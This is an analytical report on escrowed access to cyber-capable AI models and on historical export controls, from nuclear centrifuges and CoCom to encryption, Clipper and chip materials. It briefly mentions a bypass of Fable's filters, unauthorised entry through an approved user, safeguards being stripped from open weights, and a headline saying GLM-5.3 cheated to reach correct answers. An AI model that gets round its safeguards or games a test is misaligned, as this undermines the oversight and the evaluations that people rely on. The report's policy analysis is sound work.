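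The reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. But an outsider had got past the admission check through someone with legitimate access, and apparently nobody stopped the group for two weeks. Approved users can also lose their passwords, have a dishonest colleague or test a system without permission. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the company doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

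In June, the US government's shutdown order interrupted the programme. Anthropic understood the concern to be a narrow bypass of Fable's filters, in which a user asked the model to read code and fix the flaws in it. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

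The government restored access in stages, starting with Mythos 5 for about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was also told to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. The US government can therefore limit whom a custodian under American law admits.

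### How many months escrow buys

Escrow lets defenders use a capability before attackers have it, and it lets the custodian withdraw a user's access. Both advantages last only until somebody publishes an equivalent model or steals the weights. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. In mid-2026 it measured a lag of four to seven months for cyber skills. Counting from the launch of Project Glasswing on 7 April, an open model as good as Mythos Preview should have appeared between early August and early November.

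One candidate from that period is GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese developer Z.ai. On 14 August Z.ai warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). On that schedule, the weights came out just under five months after Glasswing began. In September Anthropic claimed that GLM-5.3 had "Mythos-class" hacking abilities (Ahmed's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (2026)).

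Other results put GLM-5.3 further behind. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it scored 54.4% on one test of building attacks, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, and completed 130 tasks on another, compared with 247. Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview, the model that began the countdown, so these scores don't rule out that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model (Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026)). Anthropic reports 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 on the same benchmark, though Irregular gives each developer's models different tasks.

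Withholding Mythos Preview therefore seems to have delayed open access to its level of capability by at least five months, and probably longer. If open models trail GPT-6 Astra by the measured lag, one should match it between January and April 2027, though open models may not keep up with jumps as large as those of 2026.

A rival company caught up much sooner. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in two of ten runs, within a month of the Mythos announcement. Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten, too small a difference to show which model is better. OpenAI also kept its model's weights private and filtered cyber requests, so the protection continued, but the public's safety now depended on two companies' safeguards.

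Theft would end the protection at once, because a custodian can't revoke stolen weights the way it can revoke a stolen password. Each new custodian also adds a target. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer has a 2% chance of having its weights stolen in any month. Over six months, the chance is about 11%. If three developers hold equivalent models, the chance that at least one of them loses its weights in that time is about 30%.

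Once the period ends, attackers may also pay less. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models they roughly matched.

Sceptics argue that open models already make restricting Mythos pointless. Lawfare points out that Kimi K2.5 competed well on structured cyber tasks about two months after the closed models it was tested against, but was worse at finding and exploiting new flaws. That exception matters because this is the ability Anthropic was withholding.

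The better objection is that five months may be too short. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and patching flaws, not finding them. Ten thousand serious flaws in about eight weeks is far more than volunteer maintainers can handle, and a patch doesn't protect users until they install it. A large software company can probably install patches within five months, but a hospital with old equipment may still not have done so after five years.

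Z.ai's release shows how little a very short escrow can do. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks, published a ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and restricted the most sensitive functions to vetted partners. A Beijing-based expert quoted by Baptista and Chen called this the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights. But two weeks is not long enough to fix thousands of flaws, and after that anyone could download the weights and remove the safeguards.

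### Who decides, and who has to wait

Under these programmes, a few companies decide which defenders get the best tools. The first Glasswing partners included several of the richest companies in the world, some of which compete with businesses that weren't invited. Anthropic also sells security products that run on Mythos. Because it controls who else can offer such products, it has a conflict of interest even if it makes every decision honestly.

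By June about 200 organisations had been invited. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools eventually, so at most about one in a thousand had them. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) had already warned that structured access could entrench existing inequalities between researchers, and recommended a standard protocol for granting that access.

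Access is less certain for foreign defenders. Glasswing admitted organisations outside the United States, and NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). But the June order cut off foreigners' use of Mythos 5, and American organisations regained access first. A European company that tests power grids must now pass a review involving the US government to reach Anthropic's highest tier. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Such a requirement would make foreign staff a legal risk, even in allied countries.

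Supporters of escrow can answer some of this. Publishing the weights would give small and foreign defenders the same tools as everyone else, but attackers would get those tools on the same day. Access has also widened quickly. An independent researcher couldn't apply for Glasswing in April but could apply for Mythos under Defense Access in October and expect an answer in two days. The price fell from $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) for Mythos Preview to $8 for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's individual members are worse off, since most still face the standard safeguards on Astra.

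None of this reduces the custodians' power to decide. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects of this kind. Such a body could publish its admission rules and hear appeals, which would address most complaints about conflicts of interest. It would be slower than a company, though, and slow admissions would use up much of the benefit of a five-month lead.

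### Renting chips or selling them

American chip suppliers face a similar choice. They can sell chips to a Chinese developer, or keep them in a data centre and rent them out. Washington has leverage over a sale only before the chips leave, but it keeps some leverage over a rental for as long as the customer needs the service. If a chip is useful for five years and relations break down after one, a buyer can use it for four more years, while a renter loses access.

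The delay formula gives a rough estimate of that leverage. ChinaTalk estimates that about 1.03 million of China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents are rented abroad. Losing all of them at once, with no other growth in Chinese compute, would set the country's developers as a group back by about five months if better methods cut compute needs threefold a year, or two months if they cut them 16-fold. A company that rented four fifths of its compute would fall behind by about 18 months at the slower rate or seven months at the faster one. These numbers are somewhat too high, because Chinese companies own some of the chips counted as rented.

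Renting also has a drawback for those who want to restrict China, because a Chinese customer can train a model on better chips than Washington would let it buy and then take the weights home. Cutting off its access afterwards would stop it from training another model on those servers, but it would still have the first. The cloud provider also loses money if it turns away a large customer, so it has little reason to look closely at who that customer is. The November 2026 limit on rentals gives it a reason to check, since it may struggle to buy more chips if it ignores the rule.

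So far, chip rentals also seem to have done more than sales to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, because Beijing held up purchases of H200s. But a threat to cut off access loses force each time a government carries it out. The sudden loss of Fable 5 in June gave foreign customers a good reason to keep an alternative ready, and a mass cancellation of chip rentals would give Chinese companies a similar reason to buy from Huawei.

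Overall, renting chips seems to offer more leverage, provided that the cloud company knows who its customers are and roughly how much training they do. Otherwise, a barred developer can rent the best chips in the world without anyone checking what it does with them.

### What the programmes would need to publish

The published figures mostly describe activity, such as organisations invited, credits offered and flaws found. They don't measure whether escrow made anyone safer. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many of the flaws were real, how many maintainers had patched them, and how many affected machines had installed the patch before an equivalent open model appeared. The dates matter more than the totals, because a patch that arrives after the open model protects only against later attacks. Anthropic promised in April to report within 90 days on what it had learned and on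 the fixes it could disclose.

Admission data would show which kinds of applicants are refused or kept waiting most. Each company could publish how many people and organisations applied, how many it refused and how long they waited, broken down by country, size and type of work. It could also publish how often a government asked it to exclude someone. None of this would require naming applicants or revealing which systems they protect.

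Lapses are harder to report honestly, because a company that finds no misuse may not have looked. A useful report would give the number of suspended accounts and false alarms, and how long each unauthorised entry went undetected. Independent testers could send known abusive requests through approved accounts and add the results, much as auditors test payment controls with fake invoices. They would also need to keep testing the public models, since a bypass of Fable's filters would defeat the admission checks on Mythos.

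Researchers could roughly measure the benefit of early access by comparing the groups in Glasswing's staggered launch. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April and invited about 150 more in June. If early access helped, the April group should have fixed more of its serious flaws by June than the later group, and suffered fewer successful attacks in the following months. Researchers would have to account for Anthropic choosing some of the world's best-defended companies first. They would also need both groups to share records of flaws and attacks that companies normally keep secret.

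## Earlier controls on weapons, computers, satellites and encryption

Controls on AI are too new for anyone to know how they will end. Governments have restricted nuclear equipment, machine tools, fast computers, satellites, encryption and chip materials for much longer, and some of those controls are over. The same questions apply to each control: what it covered, how many suppliers there were, how long it delayed anyone, what it cost and, if it has ended, why.

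### Nuclear suppliers and the gas centrifuge

Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. A gas centrifuge concentrates it by spinning uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift to the wall. Suppliers have tried to keep these machines from other countries since the 1950s. According to documents published by the National Security Archive, Brazil tried to buy centrifuges from a German firm in 1954, but the American occupation authorities refused to allow it. Those machines would have needed many years to make enough enriched uranium for one bomb. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on what not to sell.

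Kemp (2014), a nuclear engineer at MIT, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that these controls no longer stop a determined country. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and ordinary workshops have improved so much since then that nearly any state can build one without foreign help or controlled materials. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says he studied 21 centrifuge programmes and found that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he counted 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with very few people and resources.

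American officials had some warning. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes a report by Union Carbide, a government contractor, which concluded that a small secret centrifuge plant would not be very hard to build. According to the report, even a relatively underdeveloped country could build one, though it would need foreign help to do so quickly.

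Bomb projects slowed down over time, though they should have become faster if centrifuges have become easier to build. *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans 2012) counts seven countries that started dedicated weapons projects before 1970. All seven succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded by 2012, after about 17 years on average.

Hymans gives export controls only part of the credit for the slowdown. Suppliers expanded their control lists and began enforcing them seriously in the 1990s, at least 20 years after the slowdown began. He mostly blames bad management. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law asked an Iraqi scientist how long the first centrifuge would take. The scientist expected it to take two years but said one, and was told to do it in 45 days. The rotor cracked on its first run. Iraq spent $1 billion over ten years without producing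 any weapons-grade uranium. Libya bought everything that A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist turned black-market dealer, was selling, and inspectors later found much of it still in its packing crates.

Koch (2014), in *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs*, gives another explanation that has little to do with suppliers. In her statistical models of every known programme, governments with independent nuclear agencies were more likely to speed up their programmes, and more militarised governments less likely. Pakistan started its programme in 1972, sped it up twice in the 1970s, produced highly enriched uranium in 1983 and slowed down in 1989, possibly in part to reassure Washington. How long a programme takes therefore depends partly on how fast its leaders want to go.

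The ten extra years are thus a poor measure of what the controls achieved. The 17-year average comes from only three successful projects and leaves out those that failed, some of which might have succeeded with easier access to equipment. Controls probably did most harm to badly run programmes, which have to buy parts because, unlike competent ones, they cannot design their own centrifuges. Kemp himself accepts that technical barriers can make a state's internal weaknesses worse. Foreign help did not guarantee speed either. Iran's programme began with foreign blueprints and components and had run in secret for over 15 years by early 2003, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*.

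Nuclear supplier controls are still in force but have become harder to run. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) describes nuclear firms outsourcing more of their equipment, and more trade passing through middlemen in countries outside the suppliers' group. Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, found that traditional controls had little effect on later suppliers of weapons technology such as North Korea, though they sometimes slowed a programme or raised its cost. Pollack's (2011) review of missile policy towards Iran, Syria and North Korea is more encouraging. It ranks export-control diplomacy among the two most effective measures because it reduced supply, alongside pressure on the countries buying the missiles.

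### A bank for nuclear fuel

A country that fears losing its supply of reactor fuel has a reason to build its own enrichment plant, which could also make material for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, tried to remove that reason by keeping a reserve of fuel in Kazakhstan. This is a form of escrow, since the country gets the fuel without the technology that makes it.

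The IAEA owns a bank of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which is suitable for power stations but not for bombs, and stores it at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen. According to Enerdata, this is enough to run one 1,000-megawatt reactor. The world has about 450 reactors, so the bank could supply one or two customers during a dispute but could not cover a general shortage. Donors paid about $150 million for the project.

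The IAEA's 2010 decision, quoted in The Astana Times' *IAEA LEU Bank completes second shipment of low enriched uranium*, allows the agency to release uranium only to a country that has lost its supply through exceptional circumstances and cannot replace it on the market, from another government or by any other means. The country must also have a full inspection agreement with the IAEA, be in good standing under it, and pay for the fuel. The agency keeps the uranium in 60 cylinders and periodically recertifies them for international transport so that it can ship them promptly, according to the IAEA's *Fully stocked and operational*.

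The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that, according to the plant's operator, the bank has had no requests for fuel since it opened in December 2019. The guarantee may have reassured customers, or the ordinary market may never have failed them. To tell which, researchers would need to find a government that considered building an enrichment plant and dropped the idea because of the bank.

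Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan is willing to hold Iran's uranium, which is enriched close to weapons grade, if Washington and Tehran reach a deal. This would be harder than promising fuel to a customer, because Kazakhstan would have to keep dangerous material away from its owner.

### CoCom and the Toshiba machines

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, a committee in Paris that agreed on which goods its members would not sell to the Soviet bloc. It had 16 members by 1987, according to a document from the Reagan Library (1987), and aimed to preserve the West's lead in weapons quality. Each member enforced the rules through its own licensing office.

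The most famous breach involved machines for shaping submarine propellers. A smoother propeller makes less noise, so the submarine is harder to track. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how a Soviet trade organisation with KGB connections approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, through a small trading firm. In April 1981 the Soviet organisation obtained four milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed over 220 tonnes and could move its cutting tools along nine axes at once. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. Four smaller machines followed in 1983 for $10.7 million.

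CoCom prohibited sales of machine tools with three or more independent axes. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was selling a simpler two-axis model, and Kongsberg told its own government that its controllers were for that model. Both governments approved the exports. The sellers disguised the second batch as drilling machines. The machines would have been hard to mistake for anything else, but neither licensing office seems to have compared them with the paperwork.

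The Soviet factory in Leningrad had two of the large machines installed by December 1983. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), written by a CIA officer for the agency's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, dates the first American intelligence about the sale to 1986. Japan denied the allegation three times before it opened an investigation in April 1987. By that July, six years after the first sale, it had admitted a violation. The recent chip-smuggling cases reached charges faster, in about two and a half to nearly four years, but chips also become outdated much faster than milling machines.

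Takshashila Institution's *Technology Denial Regimes* (2026) gives the standard account of the damage. Soviet submarines became twenty times quieter, American crews could detect them from only about five miles away instead of 100, and the Pentagon estimated that compensating would cost $30 billion. Takshashila counts nine machines, while King's College London lists eight. Takshashila also compares the $30 billion with a price of $17 million, a ratio of nearly 2,000 to one. Using the price of all eight machines lowers the ratio to about 1,070 to one.

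Even that assumes the machines caused all $30 billion of damage. King's College London puts the cost at $1 billion to $100 billion and says the true figure is hard to determine. Many Defense Department officials used the CIA's findings to argue for much larger submarine budgets, so the department had an interest in a high figure.

Norwegian police found that other companies, from France, Britain, Italy and West Germany, had sold the Soviet Union 140 sophisticated milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Toshiba claimed that a French company may have supplied machines for making propellers before it did. American officials replied that the submarines became quiet only after Toshiba's eight machines arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. The timing supports the officials, but it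 isn't enough to separate the effect of those eight machines from that of the other 140.

The punishments were mild at first. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost it over $100 million in sales, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. According to a CIA (1987) document, both governments recognised that their laws did not allow penalties proportionate to the offence, and had since strengthened them. Congress imposed sanctions in August 1988 against the wishes of the Reagan administration, which didn't want to damage relations with Japan. Controls shared among allies depend on the weakest licensing office, and a government that needs an ally has good reason to limit its criticism of that ally's failures.

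CoCom also affected much ordinary trade. A speaker at the Heritage Foundation said that about $80 billion of American foreign sales were subject to controls in 1985, and that about 70% of them involved technology the United States had been selling to China without controls. The committee dissolved in 1994, after the Cold War ended. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, coordinates export lists, but each member decides for itself what to sell.

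### Supercomputer limits that kept rising

Supercomputers can help design nuclear weapons and break codes, so the United States required licences to export any machine above a certain speed. It measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a forerunner of today's total processing performance (TPP). In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers, according to GAO (1998), a report by Congress's audit office. Buyers in the first two tiers faced few restrictions. China, Russia, India and others were in the third, and countries in the fourth could buy almost nothing.

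| Date | Licence limit for third-tier countries (MTOPS) |
| --- | --- |
| Early 1993 | About 200, before the tiers existed |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in about eight years. If computers had doubled in speed every 18 months, the rule of thumb at the time, they would have become only about 40 times faster. Manufacturers were also putting more processors in each machine, which explains some of the difference. The rest is probably due to the end of the Cold War and pressure from the computer industry, whose lobby group asked for the 2002 increase in a letter.

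GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined that increase. The president had justified it by predicting that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which came close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten companies that the president's report named as makers of these servers and found that only Unisys was producing one as of May 2002. Officials had relied on industry statements and company websites, and had not formally studied what foreign suppliers could offer. In this case, the government raised the limit before servers this powerful were widely available.

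An earlier increase had a similar problem. GAO's 1998 testimony *Export Controls* found that third-tier countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and that American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors there. Russia, China and India had built their own fast computers, but GAO believed those machines had limited capabilities. When the government raised the limit in 2002, GAO pointed out that the increase would let these countries buy machines they had struggled to build themselves. So the control was still limiting which computers they could get, though nobody measured how long it delayed them.

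The better argument for giving up the controls was clustering, linking many ordinary computers to act as one large one. In December 2000 GAO itself concluded that clustering had made the controls ineffective. The State Department agreed in 2002, but a Defense Department analysis had found that a cluster could not match a single supercomputer. Both could be right, since some problems divide easily among separate machines and others need constant communication between processors. GAO also called MTOPS an outdated measure of performance.

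Higher limits also shifted work from officials to manufacturers, who had to screen buyers and report them to the government. American computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. GAO found the manufacturers' reports incomplete, and in 2002 the government still couldn't monitor what many buyers in countries such as China did with their computers.

The United States made the 2002 change without waiting for the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, who agreed to the same figure that December. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) records that the bureau raised its general control level from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS a year later. The bureau replaced the MTOPS measure in 2006.

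### Satellites under arms rules

American companies used to launch commercial satellites on Chinese rockets. After two launches failed in 1995 and 1996, the satellite makers helped investigate, and members of Congress concluded that the companies' advice could also improve Chinese missiles. From March 1999 the law treated commercial communications satellites and their parts as weapons, even when they were sold to allies. The State Department, which licenses arms sales, took over licensing their export from the Commerce Department.

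Almost every large satellite contained American parts, so the change also stopped European makers from using Chinese rockets. China launched hardly any foreign commercial satellites for about six years. Then, in 2005, a Chinese rocket launched a satellite that the French company Alcatel had built and advertised as free of American parts.

The cost to American satellite manufacturers is disputed. According to one much-quoted industry figure, their share of the world market fell from about 73% in 1995 to about 25% in 2005. But that comparison starts four years before the rule and ends after a telecommunications crash that reduced orders everywhere. Another industry series, based on revenue, shows a fall from about 63% to a little over 40%. Customers ordered only about 20 large commercial satellites in a typical year, so two orders could change the annual share by ten percentage points. European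 makers had also been improving for years. Foreign buyers openly complained about slow licences, so the rule probably lost American firms some sales, but market shares alone can't show how many.

Congress allowed the government to relax the rule in January 2013. Most commercial satellites returned to Commerce Department control in November 2014, but the ban on launches from China remained.

### Encryption and the Clipper chip

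Encryption is the clearest case of a government trying to control information. In the early 1990s, American law treated encryption software as a weapon. From 1992, companies could easily export mass-market programs only if they used secret keys of 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number an eavesdropper must try.

Export limits on key length had two weaknesses. Computers kept getting faster, and a programmer anywhere could use a longer key with almost no extra effort. In 1995 a French student broke a message protected by a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The government then allowed 56-bit keys, which take 65,536 times as long to find by trying every possibility, if companies promised to add a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In 1998 a civil liberties group, the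 Electronic Frontier Foundation, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

Encryption also had many foreign suppliers. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. His supporters later exported its source code legally as a printed book, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into a computer.

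The limits delayed strong encryption in ordinary products. Foreign users of American web browsers often had only 40-bit protection until the late 1990s. But a foreign government or a careful criminal could get stronger encryption, so the limits mostly affected people whom Washington had little reason to watch. The United States ended the policy in January 2000, when it let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a technical review. Developers never removed the old "export-grade" encryption from many websites and browsers, however, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick them into using it.

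In April 1993, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, an attempt to allow strong encryption while preserving police access. The chip encrypted each telephone call with an 80-bit key. Each chip also had a permanent key, which the government split into two halves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to hold one and the Treasury Department the other. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing the call's key, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves of the permanent key and use them to decrypt the call's key.

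In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could make a strongly encrypted call that the police couldn't unlock. The receiving chip checked the block with a code only 16 bits long, which has 65,536 possible values, so a user could try false blocks until one passed. This took less than an hour.

The chip probably failed mainly because its use was voluntary, not because of that flaw, which engineers could have fixed by lengthening the code. Customers who wanted private calls had little reason to buy a device whose keys the government held when other products did not have that drawback, and foreign customers had even less. The government bought most of the Clipper telephones itself and had effectively abandoned the chip by 1996. To make people use it, the government would have had to ban the alternatives in the United States, which it was unwilling to do.

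### Japan's restrictions on South Korea

In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to send South Korea three chemicals used to make chips and displays. It cited concerns about South Korea's export controls, but the two governments were also in a dispute over wartime forced labour. Japan supplied about 90% of South Korea's imports of photoresists, which transfer circuit patterns onto silicon, and of fluorinated polyimide, a display material. It supplied only about 40% of imports of the third chemical, hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans chips.

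South Korea replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride fastest. The value of its imports of the chemical from Japan fell by about 86% between 2018 and 2020 as chipmakers turned to Korean and other suppliers. Japan kept over three quarters of the photoresist market. Some of the apparent diversification in photoresists came from a plant in Belgium partly owned by a Japanese company, so that supply was still tied to Japan.

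The three chemicals are useful to compare because the same government restricted them on the same day. Buyers switched suppliers most where Japan controlled the least of the supply. However, Japan soon began approving photoresist shipments, so buyers had less reason to find another supplier. Samsung and SK Hynix reported no major production stoppage. The Japanese makers of hydrogen fluoride lost much of their Korean business. Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023, when the two governments repaired relations.

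### The cases compared

| Control | Suppliers | Delay | Cost | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear equipment | Few at first, more later | Some years, but nobody can say how many | Hard to separate from other policies | Still in force |
| IAEA fuel bank | One reserve beside a working market | None shown | About $150 million | Still open, with no reported requests |
| CoCom machine tools | Firms in several allied countries | Unknown | Licences for much ordinary trade | Committee dissolved in 1994 |
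| Fast computers | Mostly American and Japanese firms | Unknown | No lost sales reported in 1998 | Limit raised nearly a thousandfold by 2002 |
| Satellites | American and European firms | About six years for Chinese launches of foreign satellites | Lost market share, amount disputed | Mostly relaxed in 2014, but not for China |
| Encryption | Hundreds of products in 35 countries | Years for ordinary users, little for determined ones | Weak security that lasted until 2015 | Mostly abandoned in 2000 |
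| Clipper chip | Many alternatives | None | Unpopular telephones | Abandoned by 1996 |
| Japanese chip materials | Mostly Japanese firms for two of three | No major stoppage reported | Lost Japanese sales | Lifted in 2023 |

### Why famous cases mislead

Historians write about controls that failed spectacularly or caused a political fight, so these cases are not a random sample. When a licensing officer refuses a sale and the buyer gives up, the only record may be a form on file. Even the Toshiba sale might have stayed secret. By one account, it came to light because an employee of the trading firm contacted CoCom after trying to blackmail his colleagues; by another, it came to light because the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter.

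*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) describes a more systematic bias. A threat of sanctions works best on countries that depend on the United States, and those countries may never start a weapons programme. Most of the programmes left to study are then in countries with little to lose, where sanctions usually fail. An analyst who looked only at those programmes would conclude that sanctions don't work, even if the threat had deterred most of the countries that considered building a bomb.

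The bias can also make export controls look more effective than they were. Kemp notes that many countries with centrifuges never built weapons, and thinks they were satisfied with having the option or valued their ties with the United States. Counting every country without a bomb as a success for export controls would credit the controls with decisions that had other causes.

A fairer test would be to trace what each buyer did next for every licence a government refused in a given year. Nobody appears to have done this for CoCom or the supercomputer limits. The study of the 2007 American export rule comes closest, because it compared the product categories that BIS controlled with those it dropped.

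### How far AI controls share the features that lasted

These controls held better when there were few suppliers, the goods were physical, the supplying countries agreed and the technology changed slowly. Japan's chemicals are an example of the advantage of having few suppliers, while encryption was hard to control because anyone could copy it. The satellite rule lost force when a European company found a way to build satellites without American parts. Supercomputer limits went out of date partly because the technology changed so fast. These patterns are only tendencies, because there are few cases and several features changed together.

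Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines fit the pattern better than anything else that AI controls cover. One company makes them, its government has agreed to the restriction, and old machines stay useful for years. They are also as hard to hide as Toshiba's milling machines, though those reached Leningrad under false paperwork.

AI chips share only some of these features. Nvidia dominates supply, but Huawei is a growing alternative inside China. The chips are physical but small, and smugglers have moved them in large numbers. Buyers can also link many permitted chips together, as they did with ordinary computers in the 1990s. The technology improves quickly, and the official limits have started to rise with it. The TPP threshold for case-by-case review in 2026 is more than four times the 2022 threshold for requiring a licence. This loosens controls less than the supercomputer increases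 did, because exporters still need a licence, but the pressure from industry is similar.

A worldwide compute cap would need a broader agreement than CoCom, because it would have to include the rival as well as the allies. Governments would also have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improve, which none of them did in these cases. The American government kept raising its computer limit between 1993 and 2002, and the January 2002 increase came before the servers meant to justify it were widely available.

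Escrowed models resemble encryption in that anyone can copy the weights once they are public. Until then only a few companies hold them, so access is easier to control than encryption ever was for Washington. The Clipper chip failed partly because users could get everything it offered elsewhere without handing over their keys. Mythos gave approved users a capability that few competitors could match, so they had a reason to accept the conditions, but that reason weakens as comparable open models are released.

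The fuel bank has advantages that model escrow lacks. A customer uses up the uranium it receives and can't learn from it how to enrich more, whereas a model's answers can help train a competitor. The bank's custodian is an international agency that sells no reactors, while AI companies run their own escrow schemes and compete with some of the applicants. The US government has also already cut off foreign customers' access to models.
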